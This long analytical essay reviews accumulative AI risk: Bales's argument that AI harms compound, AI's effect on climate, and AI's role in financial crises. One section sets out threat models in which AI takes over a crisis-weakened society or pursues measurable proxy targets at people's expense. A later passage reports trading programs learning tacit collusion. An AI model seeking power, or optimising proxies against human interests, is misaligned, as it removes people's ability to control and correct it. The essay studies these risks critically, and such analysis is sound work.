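- **Catastrophe.** The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

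The interaction claim has the same form as the compounding inequality, but it applies to several harms from AI rather than to AI combined with war or climate change.

Bales assumes that in the coming decades AI will improve rapidly and spread through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research. Bales also assumes that change will be fast, but that people will be able to keep up with the help of AI tools and more flexible institutions. No single country, company or person will dominate the world, and nobody will build an AI with unlimited ambitions like the one in the paperclip story. These assumptions exclude a sudden AI takeover, so the argument may interest people who find that scenario far-fetched.

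The harms claim is the easiest to accept. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost jobs and wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of these harms already happen without advanced AI. The WannaCry cyberattack, for example, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The claim would still hold if several of the harms turned out to be minor, since it requires only that enough of them occur.

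Bales bases the interaction claim on a general mechanism rather than on specific pairs of harms, such as hackers stealing weapon designs that others developed with AI. In this mechanism, some harms leave society less able to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality may lead to unrest. Repeated attacks may use up the money and staff that governments need for other problems. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes, so they may notice less of the damage and do less about it. Disinformation may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. The strength of the interaction claim depends on evidence that AI weakens society in these ways.

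Bales accepts that harms can also offset one another. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would then reduce other harms. He sets such cases aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong, much as NASA studies the ways a space mission could fail. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show whether the interactions would do more harm than good, because he looks mainly at the harmful ones.

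### Three routes to existential catastrophe

Bales describes three ways the combined harms could become an existential catastrophe. He makes assumptions only about the starting point, so he allows for the world to change greatly along the way.

In one scenario, a small group gains extreme power. The benefits of AI go mostly to a few people, companies or countries. Autonomous weapons and surveillance help them keep control, and institutions weakened by disinformation fail to stop them. If such a regime lasted long enough, humanity could permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

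In another scenario, people gradually lose control of society without anyone seizing it. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind their rivals. The AI systems then compete on behalf of narrow interests, or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of more important things, such as wellbeing. A country that tried to stop using AI would lose out to the others, and by then people might lack the skills to take back the work.

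The last is a takeover by AI. The usual argument requires an AI that is both very capable and strongly disposed to seek power. Bales suggests that an AI would need less of both to take over a society already in crisis. People might already have given AI systems great power, and a divided society would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. He offers this as a reason to think takeover more plausible than it would be in a healthy society, not as an independent argument for it.

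The step from interacting harms to existential catastrophe is the weakest in Bales's argument. His claim about how harms interact relies on societies becoming less able to act, but a lasting dictatorship needs a very capable government. Bales notices this and suggests that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that weak states could fall to coups and then become strong. Either is possible, but each adds another condition to the argument. He also does not show why the dictatorship would survive succession disputes, rebellion or rival states.

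The first two outcomes also need not involve societal collapse, since a dictatorship or an AI-run economy might keep the factories working and most people alive. They could still count as existential catastrophes, because humanity's future could be far worse than it might have been. It is also unclear how much the interactions matter. Bales thinks a polycrisis makes people more likely to lose control to AI, but he acknowledges that this could happen without one.

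He argues only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that it is more likely than not. His model also assumes that AI's benefits will not prevent the harms he describes, an assumption he does not defend at length. He does not discuss AI's effects on the climate, and he mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war. That possibility is close to the wider claim about AI and other global crises, but he does not develop it.

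### Extensions and criticism

Bales's route through gradual loss of control overlaps with the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Governments and companies take account of ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve them, and people could lose influence even if no AI tried to take power. This could happen without a blackout or financial crash, and the economy might grow throughout. It is therefore a different danger from societal collapse, although both could be permanent.

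Several researchers have extended the accumulative hypothesis without testing it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to jobs, arguing that less widely shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could increase polarisation and eventually lead to catastrophe. It compares these pressures to the industrial revolution, which is better evidence for unrest than for catastrophe, since industrial countries went through decades of hardship and conflict but became richer and more complex. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers how repeated conversations with AI might affect people. It warns that such gradual harms attract less attention than a single dramatic disaster, but it presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that every system causes the harm.

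MISTER also appears in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review of 86 papers by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), as an example of how risks might accumulate. They identified 13 categories of large-scale risk to society but deliberately did not judge how plausible any of them were. Kasirzadeh is a co-author, so the mention is not independent support for her scenario.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more hostile to gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, and considers their forecasts rather unlikely. It says they assume, openly or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a bigger problem for a scenario that ends in collapse than for one in which the economy keeps growing. Companies need electricity, investment and working supply chains to build and run AI, and a collapsing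 society would struggle to provide them. In MISTER, the blackouts would probably shut down many of the data centres behind the propaganda and automated trading that had made society fragile. The distrust and unemployment would remain, but AI might stop adding to them.

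## Does AI make climate change more dangerous?

AI could make climate change more dangerous by adding to the warming or by leaving people less able to cope with it, but it could also slow the warming and help people cope. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, have a small effect on the world's temperature, though public debate has concentrated on the warming because they use a great deal of electricity. AI's effect on how people cope may matter more, but researchers have measured much less of it.

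### How much electricity, and how much warming?

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 TWh. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects 950 TWh for 2030 in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

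Other uses of electricity are growing too. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* puts world consumption at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for just under a tenth of the growth. Most of the rest comes from industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning.

Only part of this electricity goes to AI. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, and UA.News' *Data center emissions may rise 70% by 2030* puts the increase at about 350 TWh. These figures imply that AI-focused data centres use roughly 175 TWh in 2025, over a third of the data-centre total, and would use 525 TWh in 2030, about half. The split is approximate, because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

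Generating the electricity for all data centres releases about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. That is 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes the world emits by burning fuel. The share could reach 1% by 2030, or 1.4% if AI grows unusually fast. The IEA's central projection for 2035 is about 350 million tonnes, and an article in RiEnergia gives 500 million tonnes with rapid adoption.

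If data centres emitted 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every year from 2026 to 2100, they would emit 37.5 billion tonnes in all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that each trillion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the data centres would add about 0.017°C. Even ten times those emissions would add less than 0.2°C. According to *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026), the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

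### Coal, gas and water

A new data centre can add more emissions than global averages suggest. If it leads a power company to keep an old coal plant open, the extra emissions are those of the coal plant, which are much higher than the grid's average. Something like this may be happening in the United States. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributes a recent rise in American coal use partly to expensive gas and partly to the Trump administration's efforts to delay plant closures so that data centres have enough power.

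A one-gigawatt coal plant that runs half the time emits about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If ten such plants stayed open instead of being replaced by wind and solar power, they would add over 40 million tonnes a year, nearly a quarter of what all data centres emit now but a tiny share of the world's emissions. The increase may also be temporary, since American coal use should fall again if the planned closures go ahead.

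New gas plants built for AI data centres may run for decades, even if AI later needs less electricity. Gas may supply about 60% of the electricity for America's AI data centres by 2030, while coal supplies about half in China and renewables nearly 70% in the European Union, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. UA.News reports that in August 2026 there were plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas capacity linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity. If developers built all of it and ran it 60% of the time, it would emit roughly 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about twice what the world's data centres emit today. They are unlikely to build it all, because gas turbines are scarce and many proposed data centres will never open. The IEA expects gas plants on data-centre sites to reach only 15–27 gigawatts worldwide by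 2030.

Data centres also consume around half a cubic kilometre of water a year, according to published estimates, including water used by the power stations that supply them. That is equivalent to just over 0.01% of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres people withdraw each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Any strain on a dry area's water supply grows when many data centres share it, and the IEA finds that nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters.

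### What AI might save

AI can also reduce emissions. It can choose better routes for vehicles, find methane leaks in satellite images, and adjust a building's heating and cooling, which saves around 10% of the energy. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and four times the emissions of data centres in the central projection.

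The estimate leaves out scientific breakthroughs that AI might produce, but it assumes widespread adoption, and the IEA sees no momentum that would ensure this. The IEA warns that the total savings could still be marginal in 2035 without better access to data, equipment and skills. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that energy companies are adopting these tools too slowly to keep pace with data centres' demand for power. Many of the savings also don't depend on the data-centre boom, because software that controls a building's heating needs far less computing than a popular chatbot.

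Other estimates are higher. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent* (2025), suggest that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, food and road transport alone. They assume that AI speeds up the adoption of clean technologies, including alternatives to meat and dairy, so their result depends partly on what people choose to eat. Google and the Boston Consulting Group gave a range of 5–10% of world emissions by 2030, based on the consultancy's experience with its clients. This estimate deserves less weight, because Google sells AI and a consultancy's clients are not typical of the world economy.

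People may also respond to greater efficiency by consuming more, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car uses per kilometre by 10%, 11% more driving cancels the saving. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

AI's own electricity use shows a similar pattern. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, people would have run about 15 times as many as the year before. But the mix has changed too, and generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than answering a simple question. Some of this demand would have appeared without the efficiency gains, so not all of it is rebound.

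Economic growth could have a similar effect on a larger scale. If AI makes economies more productive, people will have more money to spend on goods and travel. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. It also estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules, or 3% of the energy that consumers use. The savings fall within the range of the increase, so AI could raise or lower energy use overall. Either way, the change is likely to be a few percent, and the IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more.

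### Better forecasts

AI may do more to limit the damage from extreme weather than to limit warming. Conventional forecasts use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water, which takes hours. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. Once trained, they can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute. In tests published in 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than Europe's leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

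Flood forecasts have improved too, especially for rivers without gauges, which are common in poor countries. Google researchers reported in 2024 that their model predicted extreme floods on such rivers five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system estimated them on the day they happened. Five days is enough time to move people and livestock, if the warning reaches people and they have somewhere to go.

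Climate change produces unprecedented weather, which is a problem for AI forecasting models because they learn from past weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that a conventional model still beat leading AI models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A weather service that gave up its conventional models to save money might therefore forecast record-breaking weather less accurately, when accuracy matters most.

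### From failed harvests to unrest

Food shortages are one of the clearest ways climate damage could combine with disruption from AI. Imports can make up for one country's bad harvest, but simultaneous failures in several countries are more dangerous. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) studied the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87% of the world's maize exports. They estimated that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their production in the same year is close to zero today, but would be 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. They assumed that farmers would not switch to more heat-tolerant maize, so these figures are probably too high if the world has decades to prepare.

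Export bans can then turn a modest shortage into a severe one. About a quarter of the world's wheat is traded internationally. If exporting countries lost wheat equal to 5% of the world harvest but kept their own people fully supplied, the whole loss would fall on exports, cutting them by a fifth. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson (2012) estimated that export restrictions and other attempts to shield domestic consumers caused about 45% of the rise in rice prices and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices between 2006 and 2008.

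The link from prices to unrest is weaker. In 2010 a heatwave ruined much of Russia's grain, the government banned exports, and wheat prices rose sharply. The Arab uprisings began a few months later. Expensive bread may have contributed, but protesters were also angry about unemployment, corruption and police violence. Many other wheat-importing countries faced the same prices without an uprising.

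The early part of the chain was visible again in 2026. American and Israeli attacks on Iran began on 28 February, and the conflict disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Nearly a third of the world's trade in urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through it. According to EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026), S&P Global warned that scarce fertiliser, expensive diesel and a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall on several continents, could together cause a food security crisis. S&P cut its forecast for Brazil's maize crop by 6 million tonnes to 137 million, and Australia's wheat harvest could fall from 28 million tonnes to 22 million.

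Farm commodity prices rose 13% in the third quarter, the head of a UN rural development agency said in Arab News' *Hormuz shipping disruption is starting to hit harvests, UN agency says*. In an extreme scenario from the International Chamber of Commerce, cereal prices rise by up to 81%, according to Világgazdaság's *Élelmiszerválság fenyeget* (2026). However, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization forecast the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). Dagens PS's *Panikläge för jordbruket* also reports that by October several nitrogen fertilisers were 25–45% cheaper than at their late-May peak.

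The fertiliser shortage and El Niño are more likely to compound each other across the world than in a single field. In one field their effects may partly overlap, because a crop that lacks water can't make full use of extra nitrogen anyway. But if lack of fertiliser cuts the harvest in South Asia while drought cuts it in Australia, importers have fewer countries to buy from, and exporters have more reason to keep their grain at home.

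AI has played no obvious part in this shortage, but it could affect a future one at every link:

- **Harvests.** In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers to help them decide when to sow. But if most farmers in a region follow the same software, one wrong forecast could hurt them all. Gas plants for data centres also compete with fertiliser factories for fuel, though even 27 gigawatts of them, running constantly, would burn little more than 1% of the world's gas.
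- **Prices.** AI can estimate crops from satellite images, so importing countries can see a shortage coming and buy early. Automated traders might also react to the same estimates at once and make prices swing further.
- **Export bans.** An early warning gives a government time to release grain from its reserves. It also gives the government time to ban exports before its neighbours do.
- **Unrest.** People could use AI to spread false reports of empty shops, which might cause panic buying. But aid can also reach the hungry faster. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people and send them cash.

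The evidence is better for the benefits than for the harms, because researchers have tested the forecasts and Togo's programme, while the false reports and automated trading are mostly hypothetical in this setting. The benefits are limited, though, because a forecast can't replace missing fertiliser, and a government that fears riots may ban exports regardless of the forecast.

### Could warming cause a collapse at all?

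Food riots can bring down a government, but societal collapse requires far more damage. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of warming, and they call for more research on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease could combine in a hotter world. They do not claim that warming will probably cause collapse, but they point out that the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than central estimates indicate.

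In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already pays too much attention to scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are still neglected and that studying them is not the same as predicting them.

Recent trends support the critics on emissions. Evans reports that world carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, and the head of the IEA believes the Hormuz crisis is "turbocharging" the switch to electricity. If he is right, the war is helping to slow climate change while also making food scarcer. Warming of 4°C this century looks less likely than it did a decade ago, but it is still possible, because 2.4°C is a lower bound on the expected warming and the climate's response to emissions is uncertain.

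People also disagree about how much harm a given amount of warming would do, and the evidence is poor. The climate scientist Johan Rockström has said that at 4°C of warming it is hard to see how the world could support eight billion people, or perhaps even half that number, but he said this in an interview and it was not the output of a model. The IPCC's population projections for 2100 range from about 7 billion to 16 billion, and the lowest reflects better education rather than famine. But these projections leave out deaths from climate change, so they can't rule out a disaster.

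The critics are probably right that warming alone is unlikely to bring down most societies this century. Kemp and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that moderate warming could be dangerous in combination with other crises. If so, the extra hundredths of a degree of warming from data centres matter much less than whether AI makes societies more fragile.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can make climate change more dangerous. They focus on harms from building AI into farming, industry and infrastructure, rather than on the electricity and water that AI uses. These harms can spread from one sector to another through feedback loops, and some may be irreversible. Conditions such as weak regulation and the concentration of power in a few companies encourage rebound effects and path dependence, in which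 early choices become too difficult to reverse. As a result, local and Indigenous knowledge can be lost, and communities and ecosystems can become less resilient. For example, farmers who rely on an app might stop learning the local signs of drought and have nothing to fall back on when the app fails.

These conclusions rest on expert judgement, not on measurements of cascades or lost resilience. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, and one of them chose which works to include. They also interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They say the interviews illustrate the harms but don't show how common they are. They concentrated on risks and acknowledge that this may make their assessment seem pessimistic. A stronger test would compare farms that depend on AI advice with similar farms that don't, in a year when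 the weather made that advice unreliable.

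## Could AI cause or worsen a financial crisis?

In a financial crisis, many people try to sell assets or withdraw money at once, and some of the banks and funds that owe them money cannot pay. AI could contribute in two separate ways. Traders, banks and depositors use AI to make decisions, and it may lead them to sell or withdraw at the same time and faster than before. Investors have also put so much money into the AI industry that disappointing profits could set off a crisis. The evidence for the investment risk is stronger because regulators can count much of the debt, while the evidence on AI trading still comes mostly from precedents and experiments.

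### Similar models and fast selling

Prices stay fairly stable when some investors want to buy while others want to sell. If many funds train similar models on the same data, those funds may all try to sell at once. Something like this happened in August 2007 to American funds that picked shares by mathematical rules. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who reconstructed the episode, suggested that one large fund sold its holdings in a hurry. That moved the prices of shares its rivals had also picked, so the rivals lost money and sold too. A simple version of the strategy lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth.

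The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was faster. An American fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and passed them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster still. The two American market regulators found that in one 14-second period these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest. Buyers returned after the exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and most prices had recovered by about three o'clock.

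Neither episode involved modern AI, and both ended quickly. A pause in trading was enough to stop the 2010 crash because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling, and few lenders had lost money they needed the next day. AI could make such episodes more frequent, but a brief fall in prices becomes a crisis only if it bankrupts an important institution before prices recover.

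Nobody knows how much trading AI now directs. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) found that over half of patent applications for algorithmic trading since 2020 had AI content, up from 19% in 2017, but patents don't measure use. Exchange-traded funds run by AI were still very small, but they replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for typical funds with human managers.

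Dependence on a few suppliers could also make firms behave alike. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers. A fault in one popular model could mislead many lenders at once, even if each had checked it carefully. Only 2% of the firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, so staff could still catch some errors. That share has probably risen, since the survey predates the most capable AI agents.

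### What experiments on AI traders found

In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their own information to copy earlier traders. They adapted an experiment that other economists had run with finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each participant receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The language models relied on their own clues more than the professionals had, and herded less. But they did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit in conditions where copying others was the best strategy.

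This result is reassuring about imitation, but traders can also act alike without copying each other. Participants in the experiment receive separate clues, whereas in a real market a thousand funds might give the same news report to the same model and all sell as a result. An experiment could test for that danger by giving the models a shared clue that is sometimes wrong.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market where several trading programs each had some information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition, a pattern known as tacit collusion. Sometimes each program held back because aggressive trading moved the price and prompted the others to retaliate. In noisier markets, the programs had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive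 trades.

In an earlier experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, two programs that set the prices of goods captured 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn. That share fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. Financial markets have many more competitors, so collusion there may be weaker. It would also do harm gradually, by making prices less informative and trading more expensive for investors. This might deepen a panic that had already begun, but would be unlikely to start one.

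### Rumours and bank runs

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank cannot repay everyone at once. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mostly technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Worried investors told the companies they funded to move their money, and the warning spread through group chats and Twitter. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion.

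J. Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks with more exposure to Twitter before the run lost more of their share value during it. The effect was stronger for banks with large losses on bonds and many uninsured deposits. Social media seems to have made these existing weaknesses more dangerous, which would be an example of risks compounding.

AI could spread false rumours that lead people to move their money out of banks. Two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, showed 500 bank customers AI-generated claims that their money was unsafe, and about 60% said they would be at least somewhat likely to move it. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, and many would check a second source first. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon moved American share prices for only a few minutes. AI assistants that move savings automatically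 might eventually be a greater danger, since they could empty an account without its owner doing anything.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank happened without a false rumour, because the bank had real losses and about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. Most households have insured deposits, so they lose nothing by leaving their money in a troubled bank. A convincing AI-generated fake is therefore most dangerous as a trigger for a run on a bank that is already weak, and rising interest rates or a wave of bad loans could weaken many banks at the same time.

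### Who is paying for the AI boom

The AI industry itself has become a possible source of such loans. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* reports that analysts' forecasts for the largest firms' spending in 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about half a year.

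Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for most of their AI investment from profits. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, argued that a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system, because investors had financed the boom mainly with shares rather than loans. A year later the IMF was much more concerned, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In 2026 most hyperscalers invested more than the cash they earned from operations, so they borrowed, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The IMF puts hyperscalers' share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024,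 according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

Hyperscalers also take on obligations that are less visible than bonds. A hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow money to build a data centre, then promise to rent it for years. The promise doesn't appear as debt on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but the hyperscaler must still pay the rent if demand for AI falls. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and commitments of this kind together exceed $4 trillion, while the European Central Bank (ECB) puts the commitments alone above $4 trillion. This discrepancy suggests that the obligations are hard to count.

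Some of the industry's sales also come from its own money. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and its share price may rise, although nobody outside the two firms has bought anything. The IMF counted 14 such circular deals since 2023, with about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. These deals can be sound, because a developer with real customers can eventually pay from its own income. But they make genuine demand hard to measure, as the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) acknowledges. One developer's failure would also reduce the sales of several suppliers that own part of it.

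Savers could lose money if AI stocks fall, even if they never chose to invest in AI. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022, so a fund that tracks the index has about half its money in them. The share depends on which firms count as AI companies. The IMF's figure for October 2025 was 33%, counting only the seven largest technology stocks, and it considered the market more concentrated than in the dot-com period, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025).

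### Why leverage decides whether a crash spreads

Between March 2000 and October 2002 the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78%, and its companies lost roughly $5 trillion in value. The United States had a mild recession and few banks failed. In April 2008 the IMF estimated losses linked to American home loans at about $565 billion, roughly a ninth of the Nasdaq loss, yet the crisis that followed was the worst since the 1930s.

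The main reason is leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets. Most people who owned dot-com shares had not borrowed to buy them, so they became poorer but nobody could force them to sell. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, had held about $31 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of just over 3% in the value of those assets would have used up the capital. It had also borrowed much of the money for very short periods, so lenders could refuse to renew the loans.

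A simple example shows how leverage turns losses into sales. A fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million, so it holds $400 million of shares, four times its own money. Prices fall by 10%. The shares are now worth $360 million, and after subtracting the debt the fund has $60 million left. If its lenders won't let it hold more than four times its own money, it can keep only $240 million of shares and must sell $120 million. In general,

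forced sales = (leverage − 1) × percentage fall in price × original holding.

A fund that borrows nothing has leverage of 1 and isn't forced to sell when prices fall. With leverage of 4, a 10% fall in prices forces the fund to sell 30% of its original holding, which lowers prices further and may force other funds to sell.

Telephone companies did borrow heavily to lay cables in the dot-com years, and many went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002, but the losses were spread among bondholders and banks that could bear them. Today's boom lies somewhere between the two cases. The hyperscalers are very profitable, unlike most dot-coms, and their shareholders would absorb the first losses. But hedge funds often invest with borrowed money, and by the IMF's count their share positions and the borrowing behind them have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' yearly output since 2024.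 Today's debt also lasts longer than much of what it paid for. The cables of the 1990s were still useful after their owners went bankrupt, while an advanced chip may be nearly worthless in a few years.

### From share prices to public budgets

If falling share prices led to a wider crisis, they would probably do so first by reducing household wealth. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-ranking official, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the dot-com scale would cost American households over $20 trillion. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. Together these figures imply that annual spending would fall by about $640 billion, or 2% of American output, which would be enough for a recession. Rich households own most shares, so the crash would affect other people mainly through lost jobs and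 lower sales.

Some AI-related firms borrow from investment funds instead of banks. Regulators know less about these loans, called private credit, than about bank loans. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reported in January 2026 that private credit to AI-related firms had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. Morgan Stanley expects private credit to provide about $700 billion for data centres between 2026 and 2028. If an AI developer stops paying rent on a data centre, the fund that lent the money for it may not be repaid. The fund's investors may then want their money back before the fund can sell the loan.

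Banks have lent to those funds. Portfolio.hu's *Vészjósló figyelmeztetés* (2025) reports that American and European banks had $4.5 trillion at stake in hedge funds, private credit and other non-banks in 2025, about 9% of their lending. Banks whose exposure was larger than their core capital held over 40% of all bank assets. The risk to banks from AI is smaller than these figures suggest, because only part of the money supports AI and banks usually get repaid first. If a fund makes $100 million of loans using $40 million borrowed from a bank, the bank loses money only if the fund loses more than $60 million. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb shocks and other financial firms more vulnerable.

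Governments would lose tax revenue just as they had to spend more. American income tax receipts fell by about 14% in 2002 after the dot-com crash, though tax cuts explain some of that. Public debt could also suffer because investors lend to governments partly in the expectation that AI will raise growth. The Bank of England warned in September 2026 that if investors stopped expecting this, government bonds could fall along with AI shares, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

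In a July 2026 Bank of England scenario, a sharp fall in AI shares lowers British output by up to 2.2 percentage points (LBC, *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*, 2026). About 36% of the damage comes through share prices and nearly half through bond markets, so counting only shareholders' losses would miss most of it. By comparison, British output fell by about 6% in the crisis of 2008–2009. The scenario describes a serious recession, which is still far from societal collapse.

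### The falls of July and November 2026

In July 2026 AI shares fell sharply, and the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had borrowed heavily to bet on AI, had to sell holdings when its lenders demanded more collateral. The Bank of England found that such sales worsened the fall but did not spread it to core markets like government bonds.

A larger fall followed early in November, after the Democrats did well in the American midterm elections and investors feared that politicians would slow the building of data centres. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on its worst day since April 2025, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Doubts about circular deals and a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia added to the selling, and later in the month Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion of their value in one week. By 1 December prices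 had partly recovered. Nvidia's shares were still 34% below their October peak, but the S&P 500 was up about 8% for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

In a single week, investors lost several times the IMF's 2008 estimate of losses on home loans, yet no major bank failed and lending continued. That counts against the most alarming predictions. But the fall was too short to test whether borrowers could keep paying their debts. A hyperscaler can meet its payments even if its shares fall for a month. It would struggle only if customers spent less on AI for a year or two, which hasn't happened.

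Share prices also look less extreme than in the summer. In December, the S&P 500 cost about 17 times its companies' expected yearly profits, the lowest ratio since 2023. But this ratio depends on profit forecasts. If profits turned out to be a third lower than expected, the same prices would be about 25 times profits.

Officials still became more worried over the year. In July, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported little evidence that AI companies' borrowing was making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought the AI boom might be helping to raise interest rates worldwide. The report's November edition describes AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and warns that several weaknesses could cause trouble at the same time.

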